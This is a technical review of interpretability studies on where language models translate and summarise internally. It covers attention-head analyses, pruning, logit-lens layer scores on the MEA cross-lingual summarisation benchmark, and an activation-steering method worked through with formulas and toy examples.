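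Another run suggests that not all of the improvement came from learning Xhosa. Fine-tuning Llama on monolingual German text raised its Xhosa-to-English translation score by 2.3 points, more than a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning on Xhosa text. The Thai text had no such effect, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Shared meaning without good translation

A pretraining experiment shows more directly that translation needs training data that other tasks hardly need. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch, each on English and one of German, French or Spanish. Removing every document that mixed the two languages, about 2% of the data, lowered average BLEU from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the parallel documents raised it to 20.2, while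 restoring documents that mixed the languages without translating raised it only to 12.4. Scores on reasoning and comprehension tests hardly changed, and question answering across languages fell by about 10% on one test and not at all on another.

Shao and colleagues then compared hidden states across languages. At layer 12 of 24, a model trained without mixed documents could still match a sentence to its translation 92.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the model trained on everything. For single words, leaving out mixed documents lowered the rate more, from 68.7% to 55.1% at layer 12 and from 40.7% to 19.7% at layer 6. The translations likewise often kept the gist but lost detail, for example by turning "kids" into the German word for "family". The models also failed to write German at all in more than half of a sample of translations from English.

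These models had much of the shared meaning that an interlingua requires but still translated badly. Parallel text seems to supply word-level correspondences and the tendency to answer in the other language. Although the models were small, this counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which translation is nothing more than reading one language and writing another. It doesn't contradict Brinton and colleagues, who make no claim about how models acquire the ability. They also expect models to have some mechanisms specific to translation, and claim only that the interlingua accounts for a large part of their performance.

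The experiments did not include summarisation. Multiple-choice questions and grammar judgements don't require a model to decide which parts of a long text to keep, so even if translation shares heads with those tasks, that doesn't imply it shares them with summarisation. If the heads in layers 13 and 14 of Llama do bring the content of a text forward in a general way, summarisation would probably need them too, but establishing that would take a separate ablation.

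## Locating summarisation in models fine-tuned to summarise

Far fewer researchers have looked for where a model summarises than for where it translates. The most direct attempt, *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (Mishra, 2025), compares GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on news summaries to find the parts that changed most. It uses the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The training data came from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of about 300,000 news articles with human-written highlights. Articles average 766 words and their summaries 53. Each training text consisted of an article, the marker "TL;DR:" and the summary.

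### Measuring what fine-tuning changed

Mishra measured three quantities in both versions of the model. The first is attention entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few:

$$H(A) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \log a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the weight that the head gives to token $i$. Suppose a head attends to four tokens. If it gives each a weight of 0.25, its entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If fine-tuning shifts the weights to 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.59. If all the weight were on one token, the entropy would be zero.

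Entropy would miss a head that moved its 0.85 from one token to another. The second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old weights $P$ and the new weights $Q$, would detect this:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

For the shift from even weights to 0.85 on one token, the divergence is 0.90. The third quantity is the average size of the activations in a layer with $N_l$ neurons:

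$$\text{ActMag}(l) = \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l} |z_i^l|$$

After fine-tuning, 62% of heads had lower entropy, or about 89 of the 144. Mishra takes this as a sign that the model had learned to focus on important content. The location of the largest changes depended on the measure:

| Measure | Where the change was largest |
|---|---|
| Divergence by layer | Layers 2 and 3, with 0.024 in layer 2 |
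| Divergence by head | Layer 6, head 8 (0.85) and layer 10, head 5 (0.78) |
| Fall in entropy | Layer 4, head 11 (−0.47) |
| Activations | Layer 5, where one neuron switched from strongly positive to strongly negative |

Mishra identifies layers 2, 3 and 5 as a "summarization circuit", based on the divergences by layer and the activations. Mishra calls them middle layers, although all three are in the lower half of the stack, and elsewhere names layers 5 to 8 as the ones that changed most.

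The layer divergences can't be simple averages of the head divergences. A single head with a divergence of 0.85 would raise the average over its layer's 12 heads to at least 0.07, about three times the highest figure for any layer. The paper doesn't explain how the two sets of figures relate.

### Fine-tuning only the selected layers

Mishra then tested the proposed circuit by fine-tuning the original model again with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices. One version apparently adapted all the layers, and the other adapted only layers 2, 3 and 5, with a quarter as many trainable parameters. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

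| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 0.137 | 0.057 | 0.102 |
| All parameters fine-tuned | 0.186 | 0.089 | 0.123 |
| Standard LoRA | 0.148 | 0.050 | 0.105 |
| LoRA in layers 2, 3 and 5 | 0.182 | 0.079 | 0.119 |

Training the three layers, all in the lower half of the model, produced 92% of the ROUGE-1 improvement that full fine-tuning did, while standard LoRA produced only 22%. Mishra didn't train any other layers for comparison, so we can't tell whether another three would have worked as well. Zhang and colleagues did include such a control for translation, and found that training random components also helped considerably.

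The comparison with standard LoRA is also of limited use. If standard LoRA adapts every layer, it can make any change that the targeted version can, so its poor result must come from how it was trained. The targeted run had a higher learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁵) and half the batch size. It made 6 passes through the data instead of 10, but because its batches were smaller, it updated the weights about 20% more times if both runs used the same articles. Standard LoRA even scored lower on ROUGE-2 than the original model, which suggests that it was poorly set up or hadn't trained for long enough.

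### Whether the parts that changed most do the summarising

Even with perfect measurements, the parts that changed most may not be the parts that summarise. Fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail also teaches a model things such as the style of the highlights, their usual length and the meaning of "TL;DR:", and some of the changes may concern only these. A component that already picked out important content before fine-tuning would need little change. A changed layer may also only be passing on a change from an earlier layer.

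The 62% figure has similar problems. If training moved each head's entropy up or down at random, entropy would fall in about half the heads, so 62% is a modest majority. Without a model fine-tuned on the same articles for some other purpose, we also can't tell whether the shift has anything to do with summarising. Focused attention isn't necessarily useful either. Many heads concentrate on the first token of a text, which gives them low entropy even though they pass on almost nothing.

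*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that attention weights do not guarantee that information flows from one token to another. A head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the attended token's hidden state, and that vector may hold nothing that later layers use.

Parts of a model that stand out in an observational analysis can have little effect on its output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) studied features, which are directions in a model's activations extracted by a separate small network. One observational method ranked one feature first for predicting the word "Turkish". Removing that feature barely changed the word's probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The ranking didn't come from a fine-tuning comparison, but Mishra's ranking of layers is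 also observational.

Ablation could test whether layers 2, 3 and 5 do the summarising. If they do, averaging out their attention should damage summaries more than doing the same to three other layers, and should damage ordinary text prediction less. Mishra acknowledges that the paper has no systematic ablations or causal tracing, and names activation patching as future work. Until someone runs these tests, "the layers that changed most in one small model" is a more accurate description than "circuit".

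### Specialised heads that a summariser can do without

An older study, *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019), shows how misleading specialised heads can be. It examined a transformer trained on the same collection of news articles, with a four-layer encoder that reads the article and a four-layer decoder that writes the summary. The study analysed 64 heads, 32 in the encoder and 32 in the decoder that attend to the article.

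Some heads had roles that looked relevant to summarising news. One decoder head focused on place names. On average, the most specialised heads gave about 30% of their attention to names of people, places and organisations, which made up only 10% of the words. Other heads attended mainly to the token just before or after the current one.

Baan and colleagues then switched off one head at a time. Only one made a significant difference to ROUGE-1, a head that the designers had trained to copy words from the article. Next, they gave every head a trainable switch, with a penalty for staying on, and retrained the model. This removed 34 of the 64 heads, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.76 to 38.67 (out of 100). The head for place names was among those removed. All the heads for neighbouring tokens were kept, and they made up almost half of the remaining 30.

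The model could adapt during pruning, so the remaining heads may have learned to do what the pruned heads did. The result therefore shows that summarising doesn't require a place-name head, but the original model may still have used the one it had. Earlier work had also pruned most heads from translation models with little loss, so this redundancy isn't unique to summarisation.

Another experiment shows that a fall in entropy is a poor guide to whether a summariser needs a head. Baan and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that can set attention weights to exactly zero, and 97% of the encoder's attention weights became zero without harming the summaries. The heads were now much more sharply focused, and switching off any one of nine heads made a significant difference. Yet pruning could remove even more heads than before, 43 of the 64, with a ROUGE-1 of 38.45. One of the remaining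 encoder heads attended almost exclusively to the word "the".

The heads' roles also varied between training runs. Baan and colleagues' earlier paper, *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (2019), compared two models that differed only in their random starting weights. The models had nearly the same average ROUGE scores, but their heads specialised differently, and the second model had no head for place names. Mishra describes a single fine-tuned GPT-2, so it is unknown whether the same layers would stand out in another run.

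Both of these summarisers had ROUGE-1 scores of about 0.39 on Mishra's scale, roughly twice the score of the best GPT-2 version. The set-ups differ, and the older models had a built-in copying mechanism, but the gap suggests that GPT-2 was a weak summariser even after training. The changes that training made to GPT-2 may therefore be poor evidence of how a competent model summarises.

### Why summarisation is harder to locate than translation

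The patching experiments on translation depend on knowing the right next word. If a patch makes "Peu" more likely at the start of a French translation, it has restored something relevant. But a summary can begin in many ways. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine models summarise 150 novels and compared the summaries with Wikipedia's. The models' average BLEU scores were only 1.9 to 6.8, compared with 1.2 for human summaries of two different novels. A low probability for the reference's next word therefore doesn't show that the model has failed.

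Judging summaries is easier to study than writing them because the output can be a single rating token. *Beyond Scores* (2026) used activation patching on models that rate summaries from 1 to 5. This locates the computation for assessing a summary, which may differ from the computation for writing one.

It is also hard to make a suitable corrupted prompt. Replacing the example translations removes the target language and little else, but few small edits to an article change which of its points matter. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) had a similar problem when studying how models judge whether a document answers a search query. Changing a few words rarely made a document irrelevant, so the experimenters replaced the entire document. The two runs then differ in everything the documents contain, so a patch carries over much more than relevance.

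Models seem to have stable preferences about what to keep in a summary. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise documents in 10 to 200 words, to see what they dropped as the summaries got shorter. With clinical trials, even the shortest summaries usually mentioned the focus of the study, while details such as statistical significance appeared mainly from 100 words upwards. The models were highly consistent between runs, but what they kept didn't match their own ratings of what was important, and matched human ratings only weakly. This suggests that there are preferences to locate inside the model, and that asking the model won't reveal them.

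It is also hard to tell when the model selects what to include. A decoder-only model computes hidden states for the whole article before it writes the first word of the summary. It could mark important passages while reading, gather them at later positions, or choose afresh for each sentence it writes. If the instruction comes at the end, as with "TL;DR:", the article's hidden states can't depend on it, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. Any selection that depends on the request must then happen after the article, though fine-tuning can change how the model reads every article.

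Attention during writing only loosely indicates what the model is drawing on. Hicke and colleagues measured how much attention each summary sentence from Qwen 3.5 9B paid to each chapter in four of the novels. Attention had a correlation of 0.32 with the chapters the sentence described. The chapter with the most attention was one of those described in 63% of cases, but the figure ranged from 86–95% for a novel with 17 chapters to 25–33% for one with 51. The match may be loose because averaging over all heads hides a few that track the right chapter closely, or because the model retrieves a chapter's content from later positions that already encode it.

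### Causal studies in newer models

No published study appears to use patching or ablation to find where a current model selects what to include in a summary, though some come close by removing attention heads. *Focusing on Language* (2025) switched off heads that were important in every language tested, about 1% of all heads in Aya-23-8B and 5% in Llama-3.2-3B. News summaries then scored an average of 12.3 and 19.2 points lower, respectively, on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference, while removing random heads had little effect. But some outputs became repetitive or nonsensical when the important heads were off, so these heads probably serve language in general.

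Retrieval heads are a more specific candidate. These heads attend to an earlier token as the model copies it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that switching them off lowered scores by up to 23.1% when the model had to extract answers from news articles, while switching off other heads had no significant effect.

The evidence that retrieval heads matter for summaries is weaker. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads removed. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, its summarisation score rose from 27.8 to 33.5, but it rose slightly more, to 34.6, when the rejected answers came from a model with a random set of other heads removed. By contrast, only the training based on retrieval heads improved the ranking of passages by relevance.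 One possible reason for the summarisation result is that the definition of retrieval heads requires exact copying, so it may miss heads that support paraphrase, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes.

The nearest thing to a causal study of content is by Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They took meeting transcripts and changed one fact in each, for example from "nearly three quarters" of primary schools doing well to "nearly two thirds". For each transcript they had two fixed summaries, one that included the original fact and one that left it out. In Falcon-7B, which has 32 layers, they patched the original hidden states back in at the changed words, one layer at a time, and measured how far each summary's average log probability per token recovered:

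$$G_l = R_l(S_{\text{full}}) - R_l(S_{\text{omit}})$$

$R_l$ is the recovery after a patch at layer $l$, $S_{\text{full}}$ is the summary with the fact, and $S_{\text{omit}}$ is the summary without it. The researchers subtracted the recovery after a patch at unrelated words. Over 57 pairs of summaries, the difference was largest at the first layer (about 0.041), stayed positive through the intermediate layers and approached zero in the last ones.

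Part of this decline is unavoidable. A patch after the last layer can't affect the summary, because no later layer uses the patched positions. But the positive values in between show that the upper layers still get some of the fact from the words that state it. Karkehabadi and colleagues supplied the summaries themselves, so the experiment tests whether a finished summary depends on a fact, not why a model would include that fact. To study that, an experimenter would have to change how important a fact is without changing its wording, perhaps by editing another part of the document, and then find which patches bring the fact back into the summary.

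## Translation and summarisation appearing together in late layers

A model that summarises an English article in Korean has to decide what to keep and translate it. It might do these in sequence, for example by forming an English summary in its middle layers and translating it in the upper ones, or it might do both at once. In June 2026 a research team released a benchmark for this task, MEA ("multi-target cross-lingual element-aware"), with a layer-by-layer analysis of models performing it. The team concluded that translation and summarisation emerge jointly in late layers, not as separate stages. Its measurements help show when the output becomes readable in the hidden states, but most of them would probably be much the same if the model did the two tasks separately.

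### A test set in 24 languages

Most work on cross-lingual summarisation deals with one target language at a time. *Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2024) introduced a version that summarises the same document into several languages, and measured whether the summaries agree with each other. MEA extends this to 24 target languages, grouped by how much text is available in them: 15 high-resource (such as Spanish, Korean and Arabic), six mid-resource (such as Greek and Bengali) and three low-resource (Burmese, Khmer and Georgian).

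The test set has 200 English articles with English reference summaries. The team translated the summaries into the other languages with Google Translate, then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check every translation for unsupported content, missing entities, unnatural phrasing and text in the wrong language. The model flagged about 3% of the 4,800 translations, mostly for minor problems, and the team regenerated those. Georgian had the most flags (16 of 200) and Thai had none.

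These counts are probably too low because the team's prompt instructed GPT-4o-mini to avoid overcorrecting and described the existing translation as likely to be good. A small model may also miss errors in languages it handles poorly, so the references are least certain for the languages in which the tested models are weakest.

### One generation or two

The team compared three ways of summarising an English article in another language. In the end-to-end method, the model summarises it directly in the target language. In one pipeline, the model summarises the article in English and then translates the summary. In the other, it translates the whole article and then summarises the translation. The table gives G-Eval scores, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, for two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The top row is the mean over all 24 languages, calculated from the team's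 per-language results.

| Target language | 2B: summarise, translate | 2B: translate, summarise | 2B: end-to-end | 9B: summarise, translate | 9B: translate, summarise | 9B: end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 3.51 | 3.52 | 3.34 | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Spanish | 4.31 | 4.43 | 4.39 | 4.72 | 4.71 | 4.71 |
| Japanese | 3.70 | 3.83 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 4.42 | 4.48 |
| Hungarian | 3.40 | 2.95 | 2.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.44 |
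| Bengali | 3.03 | 3.19 | 2.39 | 4.29 | 4.24 | 4.37 |
| Georgian | 1.60 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 4.03 | 4.18 | 4.11 |

Splitting the task helped the smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, in most languages, and by a lot in Hungarian and Bengali. It made little difference in Spanish, Vietnamese and other languages that the model writes well. Splitting the task gave Qwen3.5-9B almost no advantage.

Qwen3.5-2B scored 4.52 when summarising English articles in English, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.75. The MEA team says that cross-lingual summarisation still lags substantially behind. That is fair for Qwen3.5-2B, but Qwen3.5-9B's cross-lingual summaries scored only about 0.27 points lower on average, and its Chinese summaries scored as high as its English ones.

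The two pipelines can also differ sharply from each other. Tiny-Aya-Global is a 3.35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, trained on about 70 languages. In Khmer, it scored 4.22 when it summarised first and 4.45 end-to-end, but only 1.74 when it translated the article first. One possible cause is the limit of 1,024 generated tokens for this type of model. A whole article in Khmer script can easily exceed that, in which case the model would have summarised a truncated translation.

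G-Eval relies on a language model's judgement, which may be worse in Khmer or Georgian. The usual alternatives are no more reliable. For example, Qwen3.5-2B's end-to-end summaries in Khmer scored 1.18 out of 5 on G-Eval, close to the minimum, but their BERTScore was 0.860, higher than the 0.750 for the same model's English summaries.

Pipelines that summarise first have another advantage, which isn't visible in scores for single languages. Every version is a translation of the same English summary, so the versions should include the same information. In one set of results from *Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, such a pipeline scored between 79 and 88 for agreement across languages on CometKiwi, an automatic metric of translation quality. The other systems scored between 58 and 79.

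Qwen3.5-9B may do as well in one generation as in two steps because it handles translation and summarisation together, or because it goes through something like the two steps inside its layers. The results so far don't show which, so the MEA paper examines the model's hidden states.

### What the layer scores respond to

The team decoded the hidden state at every layer, as with the logit lens, at the positions where the model was writing its summary. One score measures translation by the language of the decoded tokens. Another measures summarisation by checking for the summary's content, with separate versions for the source language (English) and the target language. The team also tracked the probability of entities that the model got wrong.

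The logic is easier to follow with formulas. The ones below are simplified illustrations of what such scores respond to, not the team's own definitions. Let $p_{l,t}(w)$ be the probability that the lens gives to token $w$ at layer $l$ and output position $t$. If $V_k$ is the set of tokens that belong to language $k$, and $R_k$ is the set of tokens in a reference summary in that language, then

$$T_k(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ \sum_{w \in V_k} p_{l,t}(w), \qquad M_k(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ \sum_{w \in R_k} p_{l,t}(w)$$

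where $N$ is the number of tokens in the output. $T_k$ is high when the layer decodes to words of language $k$, whatever they mean. $M_k$ is high only when it decodes to words from the summary in that language. For an entity $e$ that appears in the output at position $t_e$, the equivalent is simply

$$E(l) = p_{l,t_e}(e)$$

Suppose a model is summarising an English article in German and is about to write "Stadt" (city). The English reference has "city" at this point. These probabilities are invented:

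| Decoded token | Language | In the reference? | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| city | English | Yes | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| town | English | No | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Stadt | German | Yes | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Ort | German | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| All others | Neither | No | 0.67 | 0.15 |

For this one token, the German translation score rises from 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 in the middle layer to 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 in the late one. The German summary score rises from 0.02 to 0.70. The English summary score stays near zero, going from 0.05 to 0.02, even though English words had a combined probability of 0.30 in the middle layer.

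If the article gives the year 2019 and the model mistakenly writes 2018, the score for the hallucinated entity is the probability of "2018" at the position where the model wrote it. "2019" counts as an omitted entity because it should be in the summary but isn't.

### How late the scores rise

In all three models for which the team gives exact layers, the target-language summary score and the translation score both rose slowly through the middle layers and then jumped. Judging how late the jump comes requires each model's total number of layers. Qwen lists 24 for the 2B model, and its configuration file for the 9B model gives 32. Tiny-Aya-Global has 36, according to *Tiny Aya Global*, a page from Vultr, which hosts the model.

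| Model | Layers | Layer of the sharp rise | Relative depth | Hallucinated entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 23 | 96% | Rise from about layer 20, sharply at 23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 29 | 91% | Rise gradually until layer 28, sharply at 29 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | 36 | 35 | 97% | Rise from layer 28, sharply at 35 |

"Late" here means the last tenth of the layers. In two of the models, the jump comes in the last layer if the numbering starts from zero, or the second-to-last if it starts from one.

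Before the jump, the lens mostly decoded English. This agrees with the earlier findings on translation, but it can't show whether the models used English as a pivot, because the articles were also in English. English also dominated from the middle layers onwards in Tiny-Aya-Global, although a multilingual model might be expected to show a weaker English stage. Separating the influence of the source text from a general bias towards English would require articles in a third language.

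In the Qwen models, Chinese was an exception to the common pattern. Alibaba presumably trained them on far more Chinese than most developers use, so Chinese may partly fill the role that English has in other models. Trinley and colleagues saw something similar in their Chinese-adapted Llama 2 model.

The target language also appeared briefly in the lowest layers of Qwen3.5-2B and Tiny-Aya-Global, but not in those of Qwen3.5-9B or gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The MEA team describes this as a contrast between instruction-tuned models and reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The early signal may instead come from the model's input at the current position, which is the token it has just written in the target language. The 2B model uses the same matrix for input embedding and output, so a lens applied to its lowest layers will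 tend to decode that token again. The 9B model uses separate matrices and lacks the early signal. If this is the cause, the signal reflects the previous token and is unrelated to translation. Excluding that token from the score could test this.

The paper's appendix makes the stronger claim that there is little sign of the target language "throughout the network" in the two reasoning models. This can't be true of the top layers of Qwen3.5-9B, where the main results show the target-language score rising sharply.

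The English summary score stayed near zero across all layers. This result matters most for the claim that translation and summarisation emerge together, because a model that first composed an English summary and then translated it might be expected to have a readable English summary at some layer.

### Errors at the same depth

Hallucinated entities became probable at the same layers as the rest of the output. Both Qwen models ended up giving them high probability, whereas Tiny-Aya-Global usually gave them a probability below 0.5. Omitted entities stayed near zero in most layers and never clearly rose. The team takes this as a sign that errors arise in the layers where translation and summarisation take place, and used the location of those layers to choose where to steer. It also reports far fewer such errors when the models summarised in English.

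Running a full named-entity recogniser at every layer and position would have taken too much computation, so the team used Recognizers-Text, a rule-based library that detects numbers, units, dates and times and supports only some of the 24 languages. The entity results are therefore mostly about wrong figures and dates, and don't show at which layers errors in the names of people or places appear.

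### Why the scores might rise together in any case

The following objections are reasoning from how the measurements work, and no published study appears to have tested them.

The target-language summary score can hardly rise before the translation score. A German summary consists of German words, so a layer can't match it without decoding to German. In the simplified formulas, $R_k$ is a subset of $V_k$, which means that

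$$M_k(l) \le T_k(l)$$

at every layer. Suppose a model had fully settled the content of its summary by the middle of the stack, in a form that the lens can't read as German, and the last two layers did nothing but put it into words. Both scores would then jump together at the end, exactly as they did. The two curves could still have come apart in the other direction, with German appearing first and the right content later, so the result does count against that order. It says nothing about content coming first, which is the order that a summarise-then-translate process would have.

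It is also doubtful whether a late jump has anything to do with these two tasks. The logit lens often can't read a model's final choice until near the last layer, whatever the task. Hu and colleagues saw this on school arithmetic, and Wendler and colleagues saw it on single-word translations, where there was nothing to summarise. The wrong numbers and dates in MEA also support this doubt. Digits such as "2018" look the same in English and most of the target languages, so they hardly need translating, but these errors rose at the same depth as everything else.

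The location of the hallucinations follows almost by definition. The team used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token, so every output token, right or wrong, must rank first after the last layer. An entity counts as hallucinated only if the model wrote it, so its probability must rise somewhere before the end, as it must for a correct entity. The only open question is how early. Unless hallucinated and correct entities rise at clearly different depths, the curve for hallucinations shows where output becomes readable, not where the mistake came from. The model may have misread the date at an early layer, or failed to retrieve it from the article and guessed.

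The curve for omitted entities is low at the end because the model didn't write them. The middle layers are more informative. If late layers often suppressed a date that the model had been about to write, the date's probability should rise and then fall, but the team found no clear sign of this.

The near-zero English score is better evidence because the score's definition doesn't force it to be low, but it has other possible explanations. In the worked example, the middle layer mostly decodes to "town" while the reference has "city", so the score misses a clear English stage. The translations that Wendler and colleagues studied had a single correct English word, whereas a summary can express the same content in many ways. Many German or Korean words also take several tokens. Once the model has written the first half of such a word, the next token is its ending, which has no English counterpart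 to decode. And if the middle layers represent concepts close to English words rather than the words themselves, the content of an English summary could be present and still get a low score.

The analysis also covers only the positions where the model writes. The model has processed the whole article by then and may already have marked the important passages. MEA's prompts make this plausible, because the system prompt, which comes before the article, gives the task as summarising a text in another language, but only the line after the article names that language. While the model processes the article, its context therefore specifies that it must summarise, but not whether to write in Korean or Greek. Any selection it makes at this stage must come before the translation and be independent of the target language. Scores computed only at the output positions would miss this selection.

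A similar gap affects gpt-oss-20b, because the team left out the tokens that reasoning models produce before they answer. If such a model drafts its summary in English while reasoning, it has done the two tasks one after the other in plain text. Qwen3.5-9B doesn't have this problem, since the team forced it to answer without reasoning.

### Evidence from patching in the same kinds of model

The MEA paper also says that most of the task-relevant processing happens in these late layers. That is hard to reconcile with the masking and patching experiments on translation, in which models had already settled much of the task by around the middle layers.

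The most direct comparison is with Qian and Scherrer, who also studied Qwen3.5-9B and found that it determines language and content at different depths. In Gemma 3, however, the switch to English and the appearance of the content were only one layer apart. Averaging a score over many positions and articles could easily obscure a gap that small, so two processes can look simultaneous in MEA's curves even if one happens before the other.

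The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other. The translation experiments showed that patching can detect information before the lens can decode it as a word. The middle layers can therefore already encode both the choice of Korean and the main facts, even if the lens can't decode a Korean word until layer 29. Summarising an article may also differ from translating a sentence, and no published study appears to have used patching on cross-lingual summarisation.

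The evidence supports a narrower claim than joint emergence. In these models, the words of a summary in another language become readable only in roughly the last tenth of the layers, and the lens doesn't show a finished English summary before that. This counts against the simplest version of an internal pipeline, in which the model writes out an English summary word by word and then translates it. The results are equally compatible with the model choosing the content early, in a language-independent form, and with it doing everything at once.

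### Controls that could decide the matter

The cheapest check would reuse the hidden states the team has already decoded. Instead of the total probability of summary words in the target language, one could calculate their share of all the target-language probability:

$$C_k(l) = \frac{M_k(l)}{T_k(l)}$$

In the worked example, this share is 0.02/0.03, or 67%, in the middle layer and 0.70/0.80, or 88%, in the late one. So the preference for the right content is mostly present before German becomes probable, even though both original scores rise sharply only in the late layer. The share would be noisy wherever $T_k$ is very small, so it would need to be averaged over many tokens.

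Some words, such as "the" or "said" and their equivalents, match almost any summary. Scoring each output against the reference for a different article would show how much of the summary score comes from these words. Subtracting that score from the score with the right reference leaves the part that is specific to the article. If the two scores are nearly the same until layer 23, the gradual rise in the middle layers of Qwen3.5-2B has little to do with summarising.

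Translation and summarisation should each go through the same analysis separately. The model would translate a finished English summary into Korean in one test and summarise the article in English in the other. If both curves also jump at layer 23, the jump marks the point at which Qwen3.5-2B puts any output into words. If the English summary becomes readable earlier, for example at layer 15, then putting the summary into another language does delay it, and the next question would be what the model represents in the layers between.

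Establishing what the model uses would take an intervention, which none of these checks involves. A patching experiment could follow the design of Dumas and colleagues. The model would summarise article A in German in one run and article B in Korean in another. The experimenter would copy the hidden state at the end of the first prompt into the second run, one layer at a time, and measure the probability of four prepared summaries, one of each article in each language. If a patch at some layer favours the German summary of B, the language has transferred without the content, and the two are separable at that depth. If language and content always switch at the same layer, that would be evidence for joint processing.

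A patch at the end of the prompt would leave the hidden states at the article's positions unchanged, so it could miss any selection of content that happens while the model reads the article. One could test for this by running the same article under two system prompts, one for a summary and the other for a full translation, and swapping the hidden states at those positions between the runs. If states from the summary run make the translation run drop minor details, the model had begun to summarise before it started writing and before the prompt named the target language.

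## Steering cross-lingual summaries with activations from English summaries

Qwen3.5-2B summarises English articles much better in English than in Korean or Bengali. If its hidden states while writing the English summary hold useful information, steering towards them might improve the Korean one. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026), which also introduced MEA, tests this idea. Ryu, Liu and colleagues steered just before layer 23, where their analysis had shown the words of the summary becoming readable. Average G-Eval scores rose in four of the five languages they report, mostly because of better fluency, and fell in Georgian.

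Hidden states from an English summary may also encode that the text is in English, so pushing Korean states towards them could make the model switch to English. To prevent this, the method first removes an estimate of the difference between English and the target language.

### Building the anchor

All the activations come from the same point in the model, the input to layer 23. For one article, $i$, and one target language, the procedure is:

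1. The model summarises article $i$ in English. The experimenter records the hidden state $e_{i,t}$ at each of the summary's $T$ tokens.
2. The model also summarises the other articles in English and, without steering, in the target language. The experimenter averages the hidden states over each summary, which gives $\bar e_j$ for the English summary of article $j$ and $\bar k_j$ for the one in the target language.
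3. The average difference between the two, scaled to length one, is the language direction $v_i$:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j \neq i}(\bar e_j - \bar k_j), \qquad v_i = \frac{u_i}{\|u_i\|}$$

4. The experimenter removes this direction from every hidden state of the English summary and averages what is left into a single vector, the anchor:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(e_{i,t} - (e_{i,t}\cdot v_i)\,v_i\big)$$

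5. The model summarises article $i$ in the target language again. At each new token, the hidden state $h$ moves part of the way towards the anchor before it enters layer 23:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(A_i - h)$$

$M$ is the number of articles with a summary in both languages. Leaving out article $i$ in step 3 keeps its content from influencing the direction. Ryu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for every language, so each state moves a tenth of the way to the anchor.

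With this formula, the size and direction of the change depend on the current hidden state, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. A hidden state equal to the anchor wouldn't change at all. The method changes only the position where the model is writing, so the article's hidden states stay the same.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Hidden states in Qwen3.5-2B have 2,048 dimensions, according to Qwen, but the arithmetic is easy to follow with only two. In this example, the horizontal axis is the language direction, $v = (1, 0)$, with English to the right. The vertical axis represents everything else, including content.

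Suppose the English summary's average hidden state is $(4, 3)$. Its component along $v$ is 4, and removing it gives the anchor:

$$A = (4,3) - 4\,(1,0) = (0,3)$$

The model is now writing the Korean summary, and its current hidden state is $(-2, 1)$. The steered state is

$$h' = (-2,1) + 0.1\,\big[(0,3)-(-2,1)\big] = (-2,1) + (0.2,\,0.2) = (-1.8,\,1.2)$$

The vertical component has risen from 1 to 1.2, as intended. But the horizontal one has also changed, from −2 to −1.8. This happens at every step, because the anchor has no component along $v$:

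$$h' \cdot v = (1-\alpha)\,(h \cdot v)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the state loses a tenth of its component along the language direction. So the method keeps the English component out of the anchor but still weakens any component the Korean state has in that direction. Removing the direction from $h$ as well when computing the difference would avoid this. The example would then give $(-2, 1.2)$.

Whether the loss matters depends on where zero lies. In the example, zero is between the averages for Korean (−2) and English (4), so the step moves the state towards English. If the averages were 2 and 6, the same step would move the state away from English, from 2 to 1.8. Zero isn't a neutral point between the languages in either case. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), a method for controlling the output language, instead averages hidden states over parallel texts in many languages and treats that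 average as the shared content. With only these two languages, its neutral point would be 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

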